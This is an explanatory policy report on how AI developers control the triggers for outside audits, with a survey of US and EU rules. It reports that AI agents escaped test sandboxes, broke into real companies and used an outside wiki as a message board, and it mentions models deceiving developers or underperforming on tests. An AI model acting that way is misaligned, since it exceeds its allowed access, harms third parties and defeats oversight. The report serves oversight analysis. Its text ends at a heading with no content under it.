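# Audit triggers that an AI developer controls, and safeguards against manufactured triggers

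## What is an audit trigger, and when does the developer control it?

A few companies, known in AI policy writing as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the evidence about how safe these models are is in files and logs that only the companies can open. An audit is an examination of a developer's safety claims, systems and practices by an outside party with access to that non-public information. This definition, which is close to the one proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), excludes both an academic who tests a chatbot through its public website and the company's own review team.

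An audit trigger is a condition that, when met, starts or widens an audit, inspection or investigation. For example, a rule might require outside review whenever a company trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, releases a new model, or has a serious incident. An audit started this way is an event-triggered review. A standing audit, by contrast, takes place on a fixed or random schedule, whether or not anyone has reported a problem.

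A developer-controlled trigger is an audit trigger that depends on information the audited developer holds, produces or classifies. Training runs and failed safety tests, for example, happen on the developer's own machines, and often nobody else can tell that they happened.

### Why audits wait for a trigger

Auditing everything all the time would remove the problem, but it would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. The lowest gives limited assurance. It involves a few weeks to a few months of work on one AI system, mostly sending it test inputs, and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. A moderate audit takes months, draws on internal documents and staff interviews, and might cost $1 million or more. The two highest levels need continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to all these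 figures, so they are useful only as order-of-magnitude estimates. At these prices, a company that released a model every month and gave each one a limited audit would pay between $3.6 million and $7.2 million a year.

A company that spends billions on computing can afford that sum. The number of auditors may be the tighter limit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time at the specialised bodies that assess frontier AI, and that METR, one of the best-known non-profits in the field, has 21 to 50 staff. They think auditors could probably cover the industry at the lower levels by drawing on talent from neighbouring fields, but couldn't yet audit every developer at the highest level. Scarcity is therefore a strong reason to ration deep audits, but a weaker reason to ration shallow ones.

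Triggers also allow audits to take place when there is something new to examine. A company's governance and safety culture change slowly, so an annual or semiannual audit may be enough to follow them. But training runs, releases and incidents happen at irregular times, and an audit finding can become outdated within days or weeks of a change.

If the audit threshold is too low, harmless companies pay for unnecessary audits, and auditors may do poor work to keep up. If it is too high, dangerous systems escape audit. Experts also don't yet agree on how large a change to a model should require a new review, so the first judgement falls to whoever knows about the change.

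A limited audit cannot detect an undisclosed training run or deliberate concealment, because the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. In a moderate audit, the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to catch most concealment only at the third level, which they called very difficult at best in January 2026. The audits that a trigger can realistically start today are therefore the least able to detect that an earlier trigger failed to fire.

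### Five steps from event to audit

Between the thing that happens and the auditor's arrival there are five steps:

1. An event occurs.
2. Someone detects it.
3. Someone classifies it against a definition.
4. Someone reports it.
5. Someone decides to audit.

The developer has considerable control over the event that triggers an audit, since it chooses what to train, what to test and which safeguards to leave on. It can schedule a release or split a training run, but it doesn't control every trigger, because models sometimes do things that nobody at the company intended.

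The developer alone controls detection while an event stays inside its systems, because it owns the logs and decides how closely anyone watches them. It loses that sole control when the event reaches an outsider, such as a customer or the victim of an attack, who may have logs too.

Whether an event triggers an audit depends largely on how it is classified. Someone has to decide whether a strange episode in a test was a "loss of control", a security breach or a bug, and the first person to decide is nearly always an employee of the developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that reporting rules exist to produce information about risky events, yet many definitions can only be applied by someone who already has that information. Numerical triggers are less vague but have the same problem. Someone still has to decide which computing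 counts towards a threshold, and Brundage and colleagues note that early rules focused on the first phase of training, while later phases have grown in importance.

A self-report is a developer's notice to an authority, an auditor or the public that a reportable event has occurred. The developer controls whether this report is made, unless a victim or an employee discloses the event first.

The last step is the only one where an outsider commonly makes the decision, and whether one does depends on the rule. Where a law gives a regulator the power to investigate, the regulator decides, based on whatever came through the previous four steps. Where audits are voluntary, the developer decides this too, and it can substantially influence when the work happens, what it covers and what the auditor may publish.

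### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in the summer of 2026 involved all five steps. In July OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, could attack computer systems. It ran the test, a set of problems called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off and in an isolated environment without direct internet access. The agents escaped this environment, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the breach public on July 16, when the company still did not know which model had powered the attack. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) identified its own agents as the source.

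Most of the detail on OpenAI's side comes from the technical report it published in August, so the account of who noticed what is the company's own. The report gives no single date for the event. On June 26, agents seized administrator rights on an internal server that supplied software packages to the test environment. On July 8, agents reached the public internet, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11. A rule could be worded to treat any of these as a trigger, but the June takeover happened entirely on OpenAI's machines.

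OpenAI's monitoring detected some of the June activity. An alert on June 27 led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after the server had failed, responders found signs of a full administrator-level compromise and took the server offline. Cyber tests resumed on July 7.

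OpenAI did not notice the breach of Hugging Face for about a week. Hugging Face detected it through its own monitoring. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI's investigation began after a July 19 alert about separate activity, an attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face about the credentials on July 20, they learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its breach. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That is fair for the July 19 alert, but the link to Hugging Face depended on records that Hugging Face held.

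OpenAI changed how it classified the incident as the facts came in. On June 27 the staff on duty saw nothing that required a halt. On July 5 they opened a security incident and treated it largely as a software flaw to patch. By July 21 the company was calling the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". But as Arnold and Llerena argue, it is far from clear that the law required OpenAI to report it.

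Hugging Face told the public and law enforcement. OpenAI reported itself five days after that disclosure, and only one day after it found the connection. Disclosure about the June takeover was slower. OpenAI told the maker of the server software about the flaw on July 6, but didn't tell the public how far back the agents' activity went until August. The decision to audit was also largely OpenAI's. It asked two outside research groups to examine the agents' behaviour, and Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that it limited the period they would look at.

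In both the June takeover and the July breach, OpenAI was running the same kind of test and agents defeated its controls. In July, a victim with its own logs made the matter public before OpenAI knew that it was involved. In June there was no such victim, and OpenAI handled detection, classification and reporting by itself. It would probably have done the same in July if the agents had never left its systems.

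### Four ways to influence a trigger

A developer that wants to choose when auditors come can influence the timing in four ways. Larch, a hypothetical frontier developer, operates under a rule that brings in an outside auditor whenever a model escapes its test environment.

Suppressing a trigger means keeping it from firing at all. For example, Larch's head of security hears that a model reached the internet during a test, and she tells the two engineers who saw it to close the hole without opening a ticket.

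Delaying means letting the trigger fire late. Larch must report within two weeks of confirming an escape. The evidence is complete, but managers put off the meeting that would confirm the escape until the new model has gone on sale.

Relabelling means describing the event so that it falls outside the definition. The engineers open a ticket under "escape", and the legal department changes the category to "network misconfiguration", a term that is not in the rule.

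Conversely, a developer can manufacture a trigger. Larch wants a clean audit to show investors, so its staff build a test environment with an obvious security hole, wait for a model to escape through it, and report the escape that afternoon. The auditor then examines the one system that Larch has spent a month tidying. A trigger is manufactured when somebody deliberately stages, exaggerates, times or invents the event for a purpose other than finding out the truth. The purpose matters because safety teams routinely provoke bad behaviour in models to learn from it, and a real escape during an honest test is not manufactured.

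The first three all produce a suppressed trigger, meaning one that should have fired but fired late or not at all because of what the developer did or failed to do. They are still worth distinguishing because they leave different evidence. After a relabelling, the facts are still in the file, and a second reader could restore the old category. After a delay, there are dates to compare. When the ticket was never written, the only evidence is what two engineers remember.

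All four differ from influence over an audit that is already under way. A developer can look for a lenient auditor, withhold documents or press for softer wording in the final report, and Brundage and colleagues discuss at length how to prevent this. But in those cases an outsider is already asking questions. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor can hold the refusal against it, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. If a trigger never fires, there is no auditor to request access. The distinction is less clear at the fifth step, where a developer that commissions its own audit also sets the scope, and Larch's staged escape involves both kinds of influence.

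Honest error is harder to distinguish from influence, since people do misread alerts, particularly about something new. All four forms of influence require that someone at the developer foresaw the effect on an audit and acted partly for that reason. Suppressing a trigger includes deliberate ignorance, as when a company declines to install monitoring because alerts would create duties. The decision of June 27 looks like a mistake. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not then grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another, and it concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Nothing in its account suggests that the on-call staff were thinking about auditors. But outsiders can't easily tell a mistake from deliberate suppression, because the developer holds most of the evidence of motive, such as what the staff knew that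 day and what they wrote to each other.

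## Which triggers do current rules use, and who holds the information?

Most current rules for frontier developers contain triggers, but few of these start an audit directly. Usually a triggering event requires the developer to send a report, and an official then decides whether to look further. The audits that the rules do require mostly follow a fixed schedule. A developer that suppresses a report therefore usually avoids a possible inquiry rather than a certain audit.

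### The three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All three oblige the developer to report a "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena point out that they define the term identically. An event counts if it falls into any of four categories:

- Someone without authority accesses, changes or copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a death or injury results.
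- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The laws set the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

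Arnold and Llerena object that a law limited to mass harm gives governments little information they wouldn't get anyway. Deaths and billion-dollar losses tend to become public, although people may not know at first that an AI model contributed. Deception is the only category that can apply before anyone is hurt, and it is also the one where outsiders are least likely to have their own evidence.

States set different deadlines for reporting incidents. In Illinois, according to the law firm Cooley, a developer must notify the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York also allows 72 hours. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours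 when lives are at imminent risk.

Under the "reasonable belief" wording, Larch's managers would gain no time by putting off the meeting to confirm an escape, because the 72 hours would start once Larch had learned the facts. A regulator would still have to prove when Larch learned them, mostly from Larch's own records.

None of these reports automatically triggers an audit. California and New York don't require independent audits. Cooley describes Illinois as the first US state to require them, starting January 1, 2028. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must then hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the findings.

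This is a standing audit, so hiding an incident doesn't prevent it. An auditor checking compliance could also ask whether the developer failed to report something. But the audit might come many months after the event, and the auditor would need some reason to look in the right place. Illinois also requires a summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. That schedule doesn't depend on an incident either, though the developer writes the summary. California and Illinois protect employees who raise safety concerns, which gives regulators a possible source other than the company.

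### Was the Hugging Face breach a critical safety incident?

Arnold and Llerena applied the state definition to the breach in July 2026 and concluded that OpenAI was "arguably" not obliged to report it. Nobody had died or suffered a physical injury, and the known financial damage was limited. That rules out the three categories that require harm and leaves deception, which has three elements that must all be present.

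The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information, which might count as deception. But Arnold and Llerena note that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. "Deception" is also hard to define for an AI agent, especially if the definition depends on what the agent intended.

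The behaviour must also have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. The breach began during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, but as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had designed the test to produce an attack on a real company. They consider this element arguably met.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest element to satisfy. Autonomous hacking ability raises the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI. A breach with limited losses and no injuries also falls far short of mass casualties.

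A reasonable counterargument is that OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded the developer's control, both of which the state laws list as ways a model might cause a catastrophe. But the laws also require the risk to have increased, and they set no baseline. Whether an expert sees a large increase therefore depends on what they already expected agents to be capable of. The third element is probably more debatable than Arnold and Llerena suggest, but a regulator would still have to establish all three.

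Only California's law was in force at the time, since New York's takes effect in 2027 and Illinois's in 2028. If the breach was reportable in California, OpenAI had 15 days to report it after discovering it. If OpenAI discovered it on July 20, when Hugging Face's records revealed the connection, the deadline was August 4. If OpenAI discovered it on July 5, when responders found that agents had taken over an internal server, the deadline was July 20, one day before OpenAI's public statement. Under a 72-hour rule, the deadline would have been July 23 or July 8, respectively. The discovery date depends on whether the server takeover was already a critical safety incident.

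California might have learned very little even from a mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena observe that existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. An official deciding whether to investigate would want to know how secure the test environment was, how long the company took to notice the breach, and whether anything similar had happened before. They argue that agencies need investigative powers to get these answers, because often nobody knows which details matter until after a serious event.

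### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create national rules for the same companies. Its definition of a critical safety incident resembles the state one, except that theft of weights and loss of control would both be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

The Hugging Face breach looks much easier to classify under this wording, because OpenAI's agents left the environment that was supposed to contain them. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and Arnold and Llerena warn that the phrase is hard to define. A developer might argue that it had lost control of a server or a test, but not of the model.

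Developers would have to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred. Members of the public could report through the same channel. The Under Secretary would have to review every developer's report but could choose whether to review one from the public. A victim such as Hugging Face could therefore formally report an incident, but with no guarantee that an official would read the report.

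The bill also requires a developer to publish a report on a model when it deploys a new one or makes a "substantial modification" to an existing one. A modification is substantial if it significantly changes how the model is deployed, such as by releasing its weights or adding a feature, and "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. To apply this test, someone must already understand the change well enough to judge whether it needs a risk assessment.

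The Under Secretary and the developer would share control of the test. The Under Secretary would have to set criteria for what counts as a substantial modification within 180 days of enactment. Each large developer would have to describe in its published safety framework how it determines whether a model includes one, so the developer would decide who at the company applies the criteria, when, and on what evidence.

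The definition also has a gap for internal use, because the bill defines deploying a model as making it available to third parties. If Larch gave its own researchers a much more capable version of a model and changed nothing for customers, the upgrade would probably not count as a substantial modification. Larch would still have to cover internal use in a risk summary, by default every three months.

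Audits under the bill depend on the size of the company. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an independent compliance audit every year. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization, which would assess whether the developer's safeguards are adequate and report at least once every six months.

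Two further provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives bill come closer to a true audit trigger. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of one of the largest developers at any time to check earlier findings, see whether the company had made recommended corrections, or monitor significant changes in risk. The bill lists critical safety incidents and substantial modifications only as examples of such changes, so the Under Secretary could act on other information. But if nobody reports an incident, the Under Secretary may have no reason to act.

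The other provision gives a trigger to the verification organization, which must file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that one of its earlier conclusions no longer holds. It might find that safeguards it had approved are no longer adequate, that its recommended corrections would no longer be enough, or that the developer's account of its own actions has become inaccurate or misleading. The report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Within 21 days, the developer must send the Under Secretary its response, along with the verifier's opinion of that response. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model.

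Under this bill, an outside verifier classifies the event and reports it. Detection is less independent, because the bill entitles verifiers to unredacted records, staff and systems "upon request", and a verifier can't easily request a ticket it doesn't know exists. The seven days also start when the verifier makes its determination, so concealing an event would still delay the report. The bill is still a clear improvement on a rule under which the developer performs every step.

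The bill may not become law in this form. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. On November 19, Lori Trahan, a cosponsor, published an outline of a revised version. The July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting and third-party audits, among other areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) says that stronger state laws would survive under the revision. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) says that the revision would also expand independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

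As of November 29, the full revised text was not public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. Notification brings extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, but no automatic audit.

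The developer counts the operations, so it is the first to judge whether it has crossed the threshold. But the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative if it learns that the developer failed to report it, so a developer that stays silent may still be subject to the rules. The Commission would need some evidence, such as a leak, a published technical report or an estimate based on the company's hardware.

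Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts, rather than the developer, start the process. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from the developer, including at the panel's request. Article 92 then lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either because the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. The evaluators' access may extend to source code.

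Together these articles let an examination begin without a self-report. The panel still needs grounds for suspicion, and much of what it can see comes from released models and public documents, so it would probably not learn of a test that went wrong inside a company. But once the Commission asks for information, the developer has good reason to answer honestly, because the Act allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, and it made its first binding requests that month.

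The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance with the Act, sets separate deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to make an initial report if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns of its model's involvement.

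The five-day category fits the Hugging Face breach better than anything in the state laws, because it requires neither an injury nor proof of deception. But a developer can be late to learn that its model was involved, as OpenAI was, and one with poor monitoring might never find out.

### Developers' own safety frameworks

Some triggers are in documents that the companies write themselves, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In these documents, a company typically sets capability thresholds, for example a level of skill at cyberattacks, and commits to certain safeguards or reviews when a model reaches one.

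These commitments were voluntary at first, but the law now partly requires them. California requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to Broadband Breakfast. Illinois will require large developers to define risk thresholds, assess models against them, use third-party evaluators and comply with what they publish, according to Cooley. The annual Illinois audit lets an outsider check whether the company complied.

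The developer has more control over these triggers than over any in the statutes. It chooses the threshold, designs the test, runs it and interprets the score. It can also change the framework. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a large developer that made a significant change would have to publish a justification within 30 days but wouldn't need prior approval.

The table below lists the main triggers and the party responsible at each step. "Verifier" means an independent verification organization.

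| Rule | Trigger | Who detects | Who classifies | Who reports, and when | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer, or outsiders if there is visible harm | Developer | Developer, within 15 days of discovery (24 hours if lives are at imminent risk) | State decides; no audit duty |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same | Same | Developer | Developer, within 72 hours | State decides; no audit duty |
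| Illinois SB 315 (from 2028) | Same | Same | Developer | Developer, within 72 hours of reasonable belief (24 hours if lives are at imminent risk) | State decides |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2028) | Calendar | Not needed | Not needed | Developer publishes findings within 30 days of receiving them | Annual audit |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Critical safety incident, including loss of control without harm | Developer or public | Developer, unless the public reports first | Developer, within 72 hours of reasonable belief | Under Secretary may order an extra assessment of the largest developers |
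| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Substantial modification | Developer | Developer, using government criteria | Developer, by the time of deployment | Same |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Calendar | Not needed | Not needed | Auditor or verifier | Annual audit; for the largest developers, also an assessment at least every six months |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An earlier assessment no longer holds | Verifier, using the developer's records | Verifier | Verifier, within 7 days | Corrective action or emergency order |
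| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Developer | Developer; Commission can designate | Developer, within two weeks | Extra duties |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | Developer or outsiders | Developer | Developer, within 2 to 15 days | Commission decides |
| EU AI Act, Article 90 | Suspected EU-level or systemic risk | Scientific panel | Scientific panel | Scientific panel, no fixed deadline | Information request or evaluation |
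| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Commission's own decision | Commission | Commission | Developer answers requests | Evaluation with access to the model |
| Developers' frameworks | Model crosses a capability threshold | Developer | Developer | Developer, on its own terms | Safeguards or outside review |

### How escalation criteria perform on real incidents

These rules are too new for anyone to measure how many incidents they miss. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote their own criteria for deciding which AI incidents deserve attention, applied them to ten incidents, and used the difficulties they met to criticise the EU AI Act and SB 53. They did not apply the two laws to those incidents.

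A flowchart for classifying AI incidents uses eight criteria, reduced from 27 factors in AI laws, incident databases and rules in other industries. It has three possible outcomes: "escalate", meaning the incident needs international coordination; "alert", meaning it calls for information sharing or support; and "discard". An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. Three kinds of event are then escalated immediately: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of developer control. For other events, the assessor looks for related incidents, judges the severity of the harm, and considers whether it crosses borders, whether it is reversible, and whether the event was a near miss.

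The criteria classified five of the ten incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". They worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role. For example, a state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries, and the criteria called for immediate escalation.

Harm that accumulates was harder to escalate. Users of the image generator in Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 on the severity scale, and escalation on severity required a 4. Gomez and colleagues escalated the case by grouping the images. They did the same with psychological harm to chatbot users. OpenAI had disclosed that roughly 500,000 people a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

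These two results are weaker than they look. Gomez and colleagues also report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the framework had no rule for adding up the scores. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement that the total harm was severe, and someone with an interest in a lower rating could have defended giving one.

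In one of the discarded cases, OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The case did not qualify under the framework because AI was a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of the harm. That is defensible for a definition of AI incidents, but it means that a suppressed warning may not count as one.

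Gomez and colleagues identify four weaknesses in existing rules. Most triggers apply only after harm is confirmed, even for events such as theft of weights, where the developer sees the theft but not what the thief does next. The rules treat incidents one at a time, so they miss patterns. Some thresholds are hard to test, such as "serious harm to a person's health" in the EU Act, while SB 53's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion are clear but miss moderate harm. Finally, the rules cover separate events, although some harms are continuous and have no obvious beginning.

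Gomez and colleagues point to working alternatives for several of these problems. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. EU financial regulation counts together computer failures that share a cause, and uses moderate thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. For continuous harms, Gomez and colleagues propose that developers track how common a harm is and report abnormal increases. They acknowledge that developers hold most of the data needed to set a normal level, so without common definitions each company would in effect choose its own baseline.

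Ten cases judged by one team of assessors can show that a weakness exists, but not how often it matters. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. The sample is also limited for studying developer control, because all ten incidents were already public through security researchers, journalists, governments or the companies themselves. The exercise therefore begins after someone has detected and disclosed the event. Gomez and colleagues argue that early signs of danger are visible almost only to developers, who have the least incentive to report them, and they give this as a reason for mandatory reporting. But their criteria leave out how long an incident goes unnoticed, because they consider that a property of the monitoring and not of the incident.

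## How can a developer keep a trigger from firing, and when does silence pay?

A developer that wants to avoid an audit can act long before an incident becomes public. It can avoid finding out about an event, describe it so that no rule applies, split a large change into small ones, keep its numbers under a threshold, or wait. Some of these moves are legal under current rules, and most look much like ordinary thrift or caution.

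### Not looking

A company that never reads its test records may never trigger a reporting deadline. Arnold and Llerena describe a related problem. If a company has to report something only when it comes up in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has an incentive to skip the assessment or do it carelessly. Suppose a developer must tell the state about every dangerous capability that its assessments uncover. A superficial assessment costs less than a thorough one and leaves the developer with less to report.

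Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for assessments. They would also let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that governments get the information without punishing the companies that looked for it. They also see a case for periodic reports. METR and others have argued that these would remove the temptation to rush an assessment just before a release.

A company can miss a lot in records it already has. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. Irregular, a security testing firm, built the test environments. The earliest break-in dated to April, and Anthropic had the transcripts, but it began to review them only on July 23, two days after OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face. Staff found suspicious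 runs that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. Anthropic concedes that real-time monitoring, or a more thorough reading of the transcripts and network logs, would have helped it find the problem sooner.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic avoided looking in order to escape scrutiny. But if it had, an outsider would have seen the same absence of alerts and reports until July 23.

A developer can also have an innocent reason for not looking, because a complete search is expensive. OpenAI has said that it spends more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. But Anthropic's experience suggests that a first pass over the riskiest tests can be much quicker, so while cost is a decent excuse for an incomplete search, it doesn't do much to justify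 not searching at all.

### Narrow classification

A developer that has found an event can still decide that it isn't the kind that needs reporting. Google did this in 2026, after one of its Gemini models broke into the systems of three real companies during a hacking test that Irregular ran in May. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, says that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from public online repositories in the other two. Google said the break-ins didn't warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm, and compared the episode to a "bug bounty", a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also argued its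 safety checks had worked as intended, since Gemini stopped each time before doing further damage.

The comparison with a bug bounty is weak because the target of a bug bounty invites the attack, and these three companies hadn't. The argument that the model stopped is better, because it bears on how dangerous the model is. But it concerns how to interpret the event, and nobody outside Google and Irregular could assess it while the event was secret. Jack Cable, the head of an AI security startup, objected that models were exceeding their bounds and "doing actual cyberattacks", whatever happened afterwards.

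Anthropic published its incidents and judged them closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet while Claude had been told that they weren't. That reading is reasonable, but one of the three models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. If a rule required an audit whenever a model knowingly acted outside its limits, the audit would depend on which kind of failure the developer chose to report, and the same transcripts would support either description.

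Sometimes an incident doesn't clearly fit the available categories. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says they found roughly 17,000 posts there and rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages is not clearly a security breach or a serious harm under that code.

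OpenAI's explanation was similar. In a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, it said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that an AI system's makers didn't intend. The lack of a standard may explain why no rule forced OpenAI to report, but not why the company chose to say nothing. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which is narrower than what the employees alleged. If their account is accurate, the wiki is the clearest known case from 2026 of a developer deliberately keeping an incident quiet, but so far the evidence for a motive comes from anonymous sources. On September 16, OpenAI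 released a framework for reporting incidents and six previously undisclosed examples of misalignment, Anews reports.

### Splitting a change and staying under a threshold

A rule that requires an audit after a large change gives a developer a reason to make several small ones. Suppose Larch needs an outside review whenever an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by 10% or more. It releases five updates that each raise the score by 3%. Together they raise it by about 16%, but no single update triggers a review. Evasion would be difficult to prove, because software companies often release small updates for good reasons.

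Banking law has dealt with the same trick. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people who wanted to avoid a report split their deposits into smaller sums. Congress made it an offence to split a transaction for that purpose, but a prosecutor has to prove the purpose. Another answer is to compare each new version with the last one an auditor examined, rather than with the version released the week before. A proposal by Brundage and colleagues would have this effect. Each audit would state the assumptions its findings depend on, and the findings would lapse automatically when those assumptions stopped being true. Somebody would still have to notice the change, which is easiest for the developer.

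If Larch cuts a planned training run from 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations to 9.5 × 10²⁵ to stay under the American threshold for training compute, it hasn't suppressed the trigger. The model is below the threshold, so the trigger shouldn't fire. Lawmakers may still dislike the result if Larch makes up the lost capability with methods that the threshold doesn't count. Larch does suppress the trigger if it leaves out operations that do count, for example by recording the last part of the run as a separate experiment.

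If the trigger is a capability threshold, a model can stay below it by underperforming on the test, either because the developer arranged this or because the model detected that it was being tested.

### Delay: the 2026 disclosures

A report can be late because the developer took a long time to discover the event, or because it knew and took a long time to tell anyone. Slow discovery usually points to poor monitoring, while slow disclosure is a decision, which a rule on reporting deadlines can change more directly. The cases from the summer of 2026 differ greatly in how much of the delay came from each.

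| | OpenAI, Medicare portal | Anthropic, three organisations | Google, three companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | June 19 (Australian time) | From April | May |
| Developer knew | By August 12 | July 24 | End of July |
| Developer told those affected or the authorities | September 10 | July 27 | Date not public |
| Public learned | September 24 | July 30 | September 18, after press enquiries |
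| Time to discover | Up to 54 days | About three months | Two to three months |
| Time from discovery to notice | At least 29 days | 3 days | Unknown; about seven weeks to reach the public |

#### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

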